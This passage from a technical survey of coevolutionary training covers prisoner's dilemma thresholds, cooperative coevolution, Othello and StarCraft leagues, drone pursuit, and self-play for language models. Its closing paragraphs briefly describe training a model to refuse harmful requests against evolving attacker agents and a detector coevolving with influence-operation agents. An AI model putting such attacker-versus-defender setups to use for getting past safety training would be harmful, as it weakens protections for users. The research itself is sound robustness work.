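If a share x of a single population plays tit for tat and the rest defect, the tit-for-tat players average 9 + 21x and the defectors 10 + 4x. Tit for tat leads by 17x − 1, so it spreads once its share exceeds 1/17, or 5.9 percent. In Axelrod's 151-round matches the threshold was 1/299, because a longer match gives cooperators more rounds together to make up for what they lose to defectors.

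Tit for tat's whole advantage comes from matches against copies of itself, in which it scores 30 points. A lone tit-for-tat mutant among 49 defectors has no copy to play, so it averages 9 points while the defectors average 10.1. With five copies in the population, tit for tat averages 10.7 and the defectors 10.4. Selection against the genotype is mild while it is rare, since a lone mutant leaves about 0.9 offspring on average, so a few lucky draws can produce enough copies for it to outscore the defectors.

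### The same mutant in two populations

Let x be the share of tit for tat in population A and y its share in population B. Agents in A meet only agents from B, so tit for tat outscores defection by 17y − 1 in A and by 17x − 1 in B. Whether it spreads in A therefore depends only on how common it is in B. If B contains only defectors, tit for tat declines in A whether A has one copy of it or 49.

Lucky draws in A are therefore not enough, because B needs its own cooperators at about the same time. Boza, Kun and colleagues (2012), in *Strategy Diversity Stabilizes Mutualism through Investment Cycles, Phase Polymorphism, and Spatial Bubbles*, make the same point about cooperation between species. When a successful strategy spreads in one species, a matching strategy does not automatically spread in the other, and kin selection, in which genes spread by helping relatives who carry them, cannot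 operate between species.

A large share of cooperators on one side can make up for a small share on the other. While tit for tat is common in A and rare in B, it loses ground in A but gains in B, and the result depends on whether B passes 1/17 before A falls below it. Under the replicator equation, the dividing line is the curve on which x(1 − x)¹⁶ equals y(1 − y)¹⁶. That gives these minimum shares:

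| Share of tit for tat in B at the start | Share that A needs for cooperation to spread |
|---|---|
| 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 12.7% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 30% |
| 0 | no share is enough |

One cooperator in a population of 50 is 2 percent, so by this estimate A would need about seven cooperators to go with it. The obstacle matters most when cooperation has to arise from rare mutants. Tit for tat spreads in both populations if the designer fills a tenth of each with it at the start.

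### Cooperators that lose the ability to retaliate

Cooperation inside one population is easier to start but can decay. Darwen and Yao (1995), in *On evolving robust strategies for iterated prisoner's dilemma*, followed Axelrod's one-population design. The population had nearly always converged by about generation 250, with its bias (a measure of how uniform the genotypes are) steady at 85 percent. Cooperation almost always became dominant, but some populations consisted of naive cooperators. When a defecting strategy appeared, it exploited them and the average score suddenly dropped. The score recovered when less naive cooperators emerged.

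Under the payoffs above, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 against both tit for tat and its own kind, as much as tit for tat does. While no defectors are present, selection therefore cannot favour agents that retaliate against defection, and their share drifts. A defector earns 14 against tit for tat but 50 against an unconditional cooperator, so it can invade once tit for tat makes up less than five-ninths of the cooperators. A second population does not prevent this drift, because retaliation in A has no effect on scores while B contains no defectors.

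Darwen and Yao's remedy was to add one fixed, high-quality strategy to every agent's list of opponents without letting it breed. The evolved strategies did better against both the opponents they had met in training and those they had not. Darwen and Yao also tried seeding the starting population with expert strategies, which worked best in small amounts because a heavily seeded population starts with too little diversity.

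*Automatic modularization by speciation* reports that earlier coevolutionary methods for the iterated prisoner's dilemma generalised poorly and led to sudden mass extinctions. It uses fitness sharing to divide the population into specialists, and a "gating algorithm" then lets the whole population act as one player. *Why more choices cause less cooperation in iterated prisoner's dilemma* studies players who can choose intermediate degrees of cooperation. Full cooperation is then less likely to emerge, partly because a population that has converged on an intermediate degree is unlikely to leave it.

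### Players from different species

Whether agents play their own kind affects cooperation more than whether they breed with other kinds. Hingston (2009), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma for Species*, simulated agents that could not change species but played everyone, including their own species. He started with 20 unconditional cooperators, 20 defectors and 20 tit-for-tat players, in matches averaging 50 rounds. After 100 generations, the defectors had died out in 99 of 100 runs, and tit for tat was the only survivor in 82. All three species competed for the same places and there was no mutation, so in the terms used here this is one-population coevolution with three genotypes. Tit for tat also began with a third of the places, far above the threshold it needs to spread, so the runs provide little evidence about how cooperation starts from a few mutants.

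The success of Hingston's clique strategy depends even more on how common it is. Clique agents recognise their own species, cooperate with it and defect against everyone else. A clique agent averages 1.08 points a round against tit for tat, compared with 3 against a fellow member. Hingston calculated that the clique does better than tit for tat once it exceeds 48.73 percent of the population, and it won 58 runs in 100 when the two started in equal numbers. With strictly separate populations and one species in each, a clique agent would never meet another member, so it would defect in every match.

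Hauert and Szabó (2024), in *Spontaneous symmetry breaking of cooperation between species*, did separate the two sides strictly. In their game, which has a single round, a cooperator pays a cost c to give a benefit b to a member of the other species. If partners meet at random, the replicator equation for the share x of cooperators in one species reduces to

dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x)

Cooperators and defectors in the same species receive equal help from the other species, so they differ only in the cost that cooperators bear, and cooperators die out however large the benefit b is.

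Hauert and Szabó placed two species on separate square grids, one above the other, and found that cooperators could survive. Each agent played the five nearest members of the other species and competed for space with its four neighbours in its own. Local copying creates clusters of cooperators in each grid, and where clusters in the two grids overlap, their members mostly help agents that help them in return. The clusters thus have some of the same effect as copy matches, but only weakly, since cooperation survived only if the benefit was at least 44 times the cost.

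Lowering the cost of cooperation relative to its benefit eventually made the two species behave differently, although the model's rules were the same for both. When the benefit exceeded about 460 times the cost, one species mostly cooperated and the other mostly defected. Above roughly 2,400 times, one species typically ended up with only cooperators and the other with only defectors. This resembles the split into hawks and doves, except that the exploited species keeps cooperating because it has no defectors left.

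Boza and colleagues studied repeated exchanges between two species. Each agent inherits an initial offer and a reward rate, which determines how much the agent adds in response to its payoff from the previous round. If the reward rates start high enough, both traits rise, because a generous first offer brings a quick return from a responsive partner. Once offers are high, a high reward rate leads to overinvestment, so selection lowers it. Partners then no longer respond to generosity, and offers collapse to zero. In the model, two strategies are best replies to each other only when both sides invest nothing.

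Doebeli and Knowlton had concluded that cooperation between separate populations needs spatial structure to last. Boza and colleagues found that large enough mutations could also sustain it. With such mutations, some agents were always at an earlier stage of the cycle of cooperation and defection than others, and the responsive ones restarted cooperation before it disappeared. The change was abrupt, with the average payoff falling to zero below a critical mutation size and cooperation continuing indefinitely above it. The critical size hardly depended on how often mutations occurred, but it was lower when cooperation brought higher payoffs or agents interacted locally. A designer whose two populations keep falling into mutual defection therefore has reason to try larger mutations before more frequent ones.

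### Teammates from separate populations

In cooperative coevolution, each population evolves one part of a solution and all the parts receive the same score, so the populations have no conflict of interest. Potter and De Jong's *Cooperative Coevolution* describes an architecture of this kind, intended to let useful parts emerge without a person deciding in advance how to divide the solution. They demonstrate it on a simple string-matching task, in which pressure to raise the fitness of the whole set of species drives useful parts to emerge.

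In *Cooperative Coevolution of Multi-Agent Systems*, Yong and Miikkulainen used separate populations to evolve three predators to catch one prey. The prey moved as fast as the predators and always away from the nearest one, on a map whose opposite edges joined, so chasing it in a pack could never work. Each predator had its own neural network, with ten hidden neurons drawn from ten populations of 100 neurons, and every neuron received the score of the team it had played in. These teams learned the task better than a single network that controlled all three predators. Teams whose members could see one another did worse than teams whose members saw only the prey. Yong and Miikkulainen attribute this to each population settling into a role, so that the agents can already anticipate one another's behavior.

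Part of the gain may come from smaller networks. Each neuron in the central network had 33 connection weights to evolve, because it had to handle the inputs and outputs of all three predators.

### Why good all-rounders displace the best team

Shared scores do not guarantee that the best team evolves. Suppose that each population holds three genotypes in equal shares, and a team's score depends on the pair:

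| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| A2 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 4.3 |
| A3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

A1 and B1 make the best team, but A1 does badly with every other partner. A2 does fairly well with two of its three partners and has the highest average score. Under fitness-proportional selection, A1's share falls from 33 percent to 29, 22, 12 and 3 percent over four generations. B1 declines at the same rate, which lowers A1's fitness further. Both populations end up with the genotypes that score 7 together. Neither population can leave this state by changing on its own, because A1 scores nothing with B2.

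According to *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, Wiegand called this relative overgeneralization. The paper also describes the obvious remedy, which is to score each individual by its best result over all partners instead of its average. The scores in the table would then be 10, 7 and 6, and A1 would spread.

Trying every partner takes many matches, but a few may be enough. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, argue for ignoring some of the poor results that come from badly matched teammates. In the usual version, the program pairs an agent with several random partners and keeps only the highest score. These are the expected scores in the example:

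| Random partners per agent | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

Three partners are enough to put A1 ahead. But if luck affects the scores, keeping the highest one rewards lucky agents. And if A2 and B2 also scored 10 together, best-partner scoring would rate both genotypes in each population equally. Selection would then not push the populations toward matching genotypes, and random teams would often pair A1 with B2. Programs therefore often reduce lenience as the run goes on.

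A compromise is to combine the average score with an estimate of what the agent would score with an ideal partner. Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2003), in *Improving Coevolutionary Search for Optimal Multiagent Behaviors*, found that this can help on some of the three problems they tested. In the example, A1 has higher fitness than A2 if the ideal-partner score counts for more than a quarter of fitness. But if B1's share has fallen to 10 percent and B2 and B3 split the rest, the weight has to exceed 62 percent. A fixed weight can therefore be too small in one situation and needlessly large in another. The follow-up, *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, found that the performance of a weight set in advance is quite sensitive to the properties of the problem.

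### Credit for one's own contribution

The ideal partner is usually unknown. Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, replaced it with partners from a hall of fame of good teams. They also changed how the members of a team share credit. In their basic program, an agent plays in one team per generation and receives the team's score, so a good agent in a bad team looks bad. The difference evaluation instead gives agent i

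Dᵢ = G(team) − G(team with agent i replaced by a default)

where G is the team's score. One of their tasks has simulated rovers observe points of interest, and only the closest rover's observation of each point counts. If a point is worth 10 divided by the squared distance, and two rovers are at squared distances of 2 and 4, the closer rover gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and the other gets nothing for that point.

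The difference evaluation improved performance by up to 50 percent, and adding the hall of fame raised the gain to as much as 75 percent. The second term in the formula depends only on the agent's teammates, so over many random teams it lowers the scores of all candidates for the same place by the same amount. It reduces the effect of chance in the choice of teammates but leaves A1 behind A2 in the example. The hall of fame can put A1 ahead if the program has tried A1 with B1. If it has not, the best stored team may be A2 and B2, and scoring with stored partners will increase the all-rounders' advantage.

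### Conventions that fail with strangers

Partners that have evolved together can reach a perfect score by adopting the same arbitrary convention. Suppose an agent from population A sees one of n objects and sends one of n signals, and an agent from population B has to name the object. Any code that gives each object its own signal works perfectly if both agents use it. No such code is favoured over another, so independent runs will settle on different codes.

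Cross-play reveals this. The designer runs the algorithm several times from different random starts, then pairs A's champion from one run with B's champion from another. With ten runs there are 100 pairings, ten between partners that evolved together and 90 between strangers. If every run reaches a perfect code chosen at random, the average results are:

| Objects and signals | Perfect codes | Partners from the same run | Partners from different runs |
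|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 100% | 33% |
| 5 | 120 | 100% | 20% |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 100% | 10% |

Partners from separate runs do no better than guessing, because two random codes agree on one object on average, however many objects there are. A high score with partners from the same run and a low score with partners from other runs suggests a convention, whereas low scores with both would suggest poor play. Matches against ancestors from the same run can fail to reveal the convention, because recent ancestors usually share the code.

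A single population settles on one code, so its members can all work with one another, though they would fail with agents from outside it. Separate populations can settle on conventions that depend on which population an agent belongs to. If population A is all hawks and population B is all doves, no match between the populations ends in a fight, but two agents from A would fight every time. In a game where any agent can play any other, it is therefore worth pairing agents from the same population as well.

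Competition made the independent Core War runs of Kumar and colleagues slightly more alike. Populations that cooperate through a shared code have no opponent to exploit its weaknesses. Each population's half of the code is already the best reply to the other's, so runs that settle on different codes stay different however long they continue.

A designer can address this problem by scoring agents partly with partners saved from other runs, much as Darwen and Yao added an outsider that did not breed. In the signalling game, this helps only if partners play several rounds. When the saved partners use all the codes equally often, every fixed code scores 1/n on average, so an agent can do better only by working out its partner's code during the match.

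## Experiments comparing separate populations with one population or one agent

Few experiments test the effect of separation itself. Hillis compared evolving tests with random ones, and Sims compared runs with one species and runs with two only by eye. The most careful comparison used the board game Othello, where two populations did better than one on one measure and worse on another. More recent work mostly either compares separate agents with a single agent that trains alone, or keeps the two sides separate and varies which opponents they meet.

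### Othello with a million games per run

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, and the player with more discs at the end wins. In *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013) evolved players whose genotype was a list of 64 numbers, one per square. A player scores each legal move by adding the numbers of the squares it would then hold and subtracting those of the squares its opponent would hold, and it plays the move with the highest score.

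S. Y. Chong, P. Tino and two co-authors had reported that Othello players improved more if the program dropped coevolution and scored each one against random opponents. To follow this up, Jaśkowski and colleagues compared that method with four coevolutionary ones. In all five, the best 25 players in a population of 50 survived and each produced one child, whose 64 numbers differed from its parent's by random amounts of up to 0.1. Each pair played two games, so that each player had each colour once. The researchers ran each method 120 times, with 5,000 games per generation and a million per run.

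The methods differed in where a player's 50 opponents came from. In the two-population versions, one population contained the players and the other contained testers, which were also Othello strategies.

| Opponents during training | Score against random players | Score against the other methods' players |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random players | 86.46% | 47.7% |
| 25 testers, 25 random players | 86.44% | 51.3% |
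| 25 from own population, 25 random players | 83.63% | 54.9% |
| 50 from own population | 80.34% | 50.0% |
| 50 testers | 79.97% | 46.2% |

The middle column estimates expected utility, a player's average result against opponents drawn at random from the whole strategy space. For this estimate, the best player from the last generation of each run played 50,000 games. For the last column, the 120 final players of each method formed a team, and every member of a team played every member of the other four teams.

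Without random opponents in training, separating the populations made no clear difference to expected utility, as the gap of 0.37 points was smaller than the margin of error on either figure. When half the opponents were random, the two-population method led by 2.8 points, well outside the margins. But one population beat two in direct matches, by 53.4 to 46.6 percent with random opponents in training and by 52.7 to 47.3 percent without them.

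The paper's table of significance tests appears to have two rows swapped. It lists a t-value of −20.30 for two populations with random opponents, which scored 0.02 points below random opponents alone, and −0.09 for plain two-population coevolution, which scored 6.5 points below. Exchanging the two t-values makes them agree with the scores and their margins of error.

### Performance profiles

A player's average score against random opponents depends heavily on what those opponents are like. Suppose that player P scores 88 percent against mediocre opponents and 66 percent against strong ones, while player Q scores 84 and 74 percent. If one random opponent in a hundred is strong, P averages 87.8 percent and Q averages 83.9 percent. Q has the better average only if more than a third of the opponents are strong.

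To see such differences, Jaśkowski and colleagues devised the performance profile, which plots a player's score against the strength of its opponents. To rate the opponents, they generated 500,000 random players and had each play 1,000 pairs of games against other random players. This took a billion games, but they could reuse the rated opponents in later tests. They then sorted the opponents into 100 bins by strength and measured the average score of each method's final players against every bin.

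The profiles fall as opponents get stronger, some faster than others. Players that had trained only on random opponents scored about 90 percent against opponents rated at 40 percent, as well as any method did, but their scores then dropped steeply. Above a rating of roughly 68 percent, the one-population players that had met some random opponents did better. Those players had the flattest profile and caught up with the two-population hybrid at a rating of about 75 percent.

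This explains the reversal in the table. Strong opponents are so rare among random players that skill against them barely affects expected utility. In the team matches, every opponent had evolved over a million games, so skill against strong opponents decided the result.

However, the last step of the explanation is an extrapolation. None of the 500,000 random players had a rating above 80 percent, and the final players of the five methods averaged between 80 and 86 percent. The profiles therefore don't quite cover opponents as strong as those in the team matches, and Jaśkowski and colleagues assume that the trends continue.

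They could not fully explain why random opponents helped coevolution so much, since most random opponents are mediocre and should pose little challenge to players that have evolved for many generations. They guess that random opponents prevent forgetting.

### What else differed between the Othello designs

The one-population and two-population programs also selected opponents by different rules. Players in the single population survived by winning, while testers in the two-population program survived by distinguishing between players, under the weighted rule that did best in Yo and de Jong's comparison. A tester can play Othello badly and still make useful distinctions, so players in the two-population runs may have faced weaker opponents. That could explain their poorer results in direct matches even if copies and takeover had no effect.

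Giving every method 2,500 pairings per generation also removed an advantage of a single population, since fifty players form only 1,225 pairs. If the one-population program reached 2,500 by playing each pair twice, the repeats added almost nothing, because these players use chance only to break ties between moves. Without repeats, it could have run for about twice as many generations with the same total number of pairings.

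Jaśkowski and colleagues did not count surviving genotypes, so their experiment provides no evidence on whether separation prevents takeover. Their selection rule lets a family at most double each generation, but one player's descendants could still fill a population of 50 in six generations, with or without a separate population of testers.

Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Performance Profile*, removed one difference between the designs by scoring testers simply on how many points they took from the players. They also filled the sparse ends of the profile by evolving some opponents for strength and others for weakness, instead of relying on random generation. This can favour some kinds of opponent over others, but for Othello they found the bias negligible.

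The study added a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the general pattern held. Players evolved against random opponents did well against mediocre opponents, while coevolved players did better against strong ones.

### A single agent that sets its own problems

Some language-model training uses the extreme form of one-population coevolution, in which a single model takes both sides. In Absolute Zero Reasoner, a 2025 method, a model writes programming puzzles and then solves them, while another program runs the code to check the answers. To solve a puzzle, the model must find a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or the program itself.

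Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, compared this single agent with four teachers, which only write puzzles, and four students, which only solve them. Each agent was an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes the behaviour of a language model. All the agents used the same frozen model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has about seven billion weights. An adapter takes up tens of megabytes and the model tens of gigabytes, so one machine can train many agents at once.

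A student gets eight attempts at each puzzle. It earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a reply in the wrong format. The teacher earns the fraction of attempts that failed, but nothing if all eight failed, and it loses a point if the puzzle does not run properly. Its best puzzle is one that the student solves once in eight attempts, which earns 0.875. Like Cartlidge's reduced virulence, this rule removes the reward for being unbeatable.

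At every step, the program pairs teachers with students, favouring pairs whose ratings predict an even match. Every ten steps, it removes the lowest-rated adapter on each side and makes a new one from the top-rated adapters. One kind of mutation adds noise to a random third of an adapter's layers. One kind of recombination takes each layer from either parent with equal probability. Between replacements, reinforcement learning adjusts every adapter's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. PopuLoRA is therefore only partly a genetic algorithm, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues attribute new behaviour to the reinforcement learning rather than the breeding.

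The single agent drifted towards easy problems. Its success rate rose until it solved almost every problem it wrote, while its programs became shorter and simpler on all four measures of complexity. By step 100, its most trivial puzzle was a function that multiplied a number by three. This resembles Pollack and Blair's mediocre stable states.

With separate teachers and students, the students' success rate rose and fell repeatedly as teachers found puzzles the students couldn't solve and the students caught up. The puzzles kept getting more complex throughout the 200-step run. Their range also kept growing after the range of the single agent's puzzles had stopped.

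The students had a lower success rate in training but did better than the single agent on benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the eight adapters averaged 27.0 percent, compared with 17.3 for the single agent. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, they averaged 69.8 percent, compared with 59.4, even though they had trained only on programming puzzles. The gains on the two easier programming benchmarks were less than two points each.

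The appendix lists different scores for the single agent, which reduce some of these gains. Its MATH-500 score there is 65.5 with a standard deviation of 6.1, so the population's lead falls from about ten points to about four, less than the standard deviation. The single agent is also slightly ahead on AIME 2024 and GSM8K, although the main text puts the population ahead on every mathematics benchmark. The gain on LiveCodeBench remains, since the single agent scores 16.5 in the appendix.

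### Sources of the PopuLoRA gain

Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave each adapter the same number of training steps as the single agent, so the eight adapters together had 1,600 steps and the single agent 200. The extra training added relatively little time because the adapters share the frozen model and the program can process their work together. The researchers estimated that the population needed 80 hours and the single agent 61 on the same machine.

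They did not give a single agent eight times the training, or run eight single agents and average or select among them. More steps might not have helped an agent whose puzzles were already trivial. As a partial check, they compared their students with the released version of Absolute Zero Reasoner, which had 300 steps of training that could change all the model's weights. The best student equalled or beat it on most benchmarks, but they picked that student using the same benchmark scores, which biases the comparison in the population's favour.

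The runs with other population sizes help more. These are the students' scores in percent, with the untrained model and the single agent for comparison:

| | Average of ten benchmarks | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 38.8 | 14.3 | 55.0 |
| Single agent | 42.3 | 16.5 | 65.5 |
| One teacher, one student | 45.4 | 17.3 | 73.8 |
| Four teachers, four students | 45.5 | 27.4 | 70.0 |
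| Eight teachers, eight students, half the training | 42.5 | 20.9 | 66.6 |

A single teacher and a single student did as well overall as four of each, and better on MATH-500. Most of the average gain therefore came from giving the two jobs to different agents, as Creus Castanyer and colleagues also conclude. The gain over a single agent is about three points, roughly the standard deviation of the single agent's average, so the gain itself is uncertain. Four of each did clearly better than one of each only on LiveCodeBench and on Minerva, another mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, the four students averaged 30.5 percent and the single student scored 22.8 percent. The run with eight of each stopped at step 100, so it is not evidence of what a larger population would have achieved with full training.

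All eight adapters in the four-and-four run, teachers included, scored between 26.9 and 27.5 percent on LiveCodeBench. If the students had improved by practising on hard puzzles, one would expect them to do noticeably better than the teachers, which had only written them. Writing difficult programs may be equally good practice, but the experiment does not test this.

The breeding step may not have contributed much. A new adapter needed 10 to 20 training steps to recover its parents' level, but the program removed the weakest adapters every ten steps, so a new one could be removed before it caught up. The published comparisons vary the population size, but none includes a run without breeding.

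The shared model also limits how separate the populations are. Teachers and students differ only in their adapters, which are around a thousandth of the model's size. If the underlying model never writes a certain kind of puzzle, all the teachers may fail to write it too. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and they leave open whether the effect would occur with other models and tasks.

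*Search Self-play* (2025) describes a related experiment on whether the opponent has to keep learning. It involved a proposer, which sets search tasks, and a solver. Training both gave a higher average score than training either one against a fixed partner. When only the solver learned, its reward quickly rose to nearly 0.9 and then levelled off, because it had mastered the tasks that the fixed proposer could set. Like Pagie and Mitchell's result, this supports evolving opponents, but the experiment did not directly test whether those opponents need a separate population.

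### AlphaStar's league

A program can also combine self-play with separate opponents. The best-known example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained in 2019 to play StarCraft II, a real-time video game in which players build an economy and an army and see only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues warn in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that an agent that only plays itself learns fast but may cycle indefinitely.

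Their league had 12 agents, four for each of the game's three races:

| Kind of agent | Number | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents, including itself, and stored versions of every agent |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents only |
| League exploiter | 6 | Stored versions of every agent |

From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the store, which held almost 900 players by the end. Main agents and league exploiters played more games against the stored opponents that beat them most often, a method Vinyals and colleagues call prioritized fictitious self-play.

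The exploiters looked for flaws in the main agents or in the league as a whole, as Hillis's parasites did with his networks, and did not need to be good all-round players. The program periodically reset exploiters to an early version that had learned by imitating human games, so that they would look for new flaws instead of refining old attacks. A main agent trained partly against copies of itself and partly against opponents with a separate history. The agents improved by reinforcement learning, and the league did not recombine them as a genetic algorithm would.

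After 44 days on 384 specialised chips, the main agents ranked above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. To find out what mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map, with one race playing itself. They measured strength in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. They also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, as a sign of forgetting. The first four versions had only main agents:

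| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1519 | 46% |
| Past versions, chosen evenly | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, difficult ones more often | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half current version, half difficult past versions | 1540 | 71% |
| The same half-and-half mixture, plus main exploiters | 1693 | |
| The same, plus league exploiters | 1824 | |

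Pure self-play produced strong agents that forgot how to beat earlier versions. Training only against past versions prevented most of the forgetting but produced much weaker agents in the same number of steps. Mixing the two produced agents as strong as the first and as resistant to forgetting as the second. Adding exploiters then raised the rating by 284 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 84 percent of games against the version without them.

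This experiment is the best evidence for adding separate opponents to a system that already uses self-play. However, a league with exploiters trains more agents, so if the limit of ten billion steps applied to each agent, part of the gain may come from the additional computation. The experiment also did not test a league with exploiters but no self-play, so it cannot show whether the main agents still needed to play themselves.

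Few groups had the resources to run a league on this scale. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to copy the design with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Its system could generate games at only 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learn from them at 1/30. In the later *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, exploiters pursue specified goals, which makes them better at finding weaknesses. Agents also learn to infer what an opponent is doing during a game.

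The exploiters also serve a different purpose from ordinary self-play. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) describes self-play as a search for the most robust solutions, not for every way to beat a given opponent.

### Drone pursuit with three ways of choosing opponents

Two drone studies from 2026 tested AlphaStar's way of choosing past opponents on tasks where the sides have different roles. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a pursuer drone to keep an evader in view and the evader to escape, with separate neural networks for the two throughout. Tang and colleagues call all their training methods self-play, but no drone ever trained against a copy of itself, so the study compares ways of choosing opponents within a two-population design.

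In the simplest method, the latest pursuer and the latest evader train against each other. In the next, each trains against frozen past versions of the other, all equally likely. The last also uses past versions but picks the difficult ones more often. If fᵢ is the current drone's failure rate against stored opponent i, and there are K opponents in store, the chance of meeting opponent i is

pᵢ = 0.9 fᵢ/(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_K) + 0.1/K

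The last term gives even the easiest opponent some chance of selection, so the drone is less likely to forget how to beat it.

Training against past versions takes more simulation because only one drone learns from each match, whereas both learn when two current drones meet. Tang and colleagues therefore ran 2,048 simulated arenas at once for the latest-opponent method and 4,096 for the other two, so that each drone learned from the same amount of experience. They trained two pairs of drones with each method, for 30,000 updates per drone.

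In matches among the learned drones, the latest-opponent method produced the best pursuers and the best evaders on average. Pursuers that had trained mainly on difficult past opponents did better against the evaders from both history methods. Against a pursuer that followed a fixed program, the evaders ranked differently:

| How the evaders trained | Share of time in the fixed pursuer's view |
|---|---|
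| Against the latest pursuer | 12.3% |
| Against past pursuers, chosen evenly | 6.1% |
| Against past pursuers, difficult ones more often | 5.3% |

The evaders in the first row had got worse at staying out of view. They were in view 9.5 percent of the time before this stage of training and 4.0 percent after 2,000 updates, but the figure then rose again. Their pursuers also got worse, although they appeared to improve. In one run, the pursuer kept its current opponent in view 16 percent of the time at the start and 91 percent at the end. But against the evader saved at update 10,000, its rate fell from 73 percent at that point to 54 percent at the end. The fall was larger in the other run.

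With only two pairs of drones per method, the averages are not reliable enough to rank the methods. The evidence of forgetting is more convincing because forgetting appeared in both runs and the comparison used fixed opponents.

Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a large advantage for past opponents. In their simulation, three drones with nets chased one evader. The sides trained in turn, and each kept a store of its past versions. In half of the matches a side met the latest opponent, and in the other half it met a stored one, with a stronger preference for difficult opponents than in AgilePE. For a store of three opponents, the rules give these chances of selection:

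| Failure rate against the stored opponent | Even choice | AgilePE's rule | Gavin and Bronz's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 23% |
| 90% | 33% | 57% | 76% |

Gavin and Bronz compared this method with training against only the latest opponent and with training against a drone that followed fixed rules. They ran 10,000 test matches for each pairing. The table shows how often the pursuers caught the evader:

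| How the pursuers trained | Fixed-rule evader | Evader trained against the latest pursuers | Evader trained on latest and past pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a fixed-rule evader | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Against the latest evader | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Against latest and past evaders | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The pursuers that had trained on past and latest evaders did better against every evader in the table, including the fixed-rule one that the first group had trained against. Ten thousand matches accurately measure how well these drones perform, but they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated from a different random start.

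The studies differ in several ways that might explain the disagreement. Tang and colleagues' history methods left out current opponents after the initial training, whereas Gavin and Bronz used them in half of all matches. In AlphaStar's smaller experiments, adding current opponents to past ones raised Elo by 267 points. Gavin and Bronz also updated one side at a time, used three pursuers against one evader, and measured success by catches rather than time in view. It makes sense for a designer to try a mixture of current and past opponents before giving up on either.

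### Separate opponents in language-model training

Language-model systems have adopted parts of the league, usually without the exploiters. *IB-RL* (2026) describes two dialogue agents that learn separately, one for each side of a conversation, each with a limited store of past versions. At every iteration, the program randomly chooses whether both agents face the current opponent or one faces a stored version while the other faces the current one. The agents also learn at different speeds and intervals, because large simultaneous changes to both can destabilise training.

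*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) applies a similar method to agents that run influence campaigns and a detector that tries to identify them. The system stores every past detector and every batch of agent behaviour. With a set probability, each side trains on an item drawn uniformly at random from the store, and otherwise on the current opponent. The detector starts from random weights, so it first trains alone against a frozen agent to become a useful opponent before the agent starts training. The system has no exploiters.

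Other systems use several kinds of opponent. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work back to AlphaStar. One of its examples trains a model against a varied population of attackers to refuse harmful requests, so that the model does not adapt to just one style of attack. Another, TriPlay-RL, trains an attacker, a defender and an evaluator together. The evaluator judges whether the defender's replies are safe, so the scoring rule changes during training along with both players.
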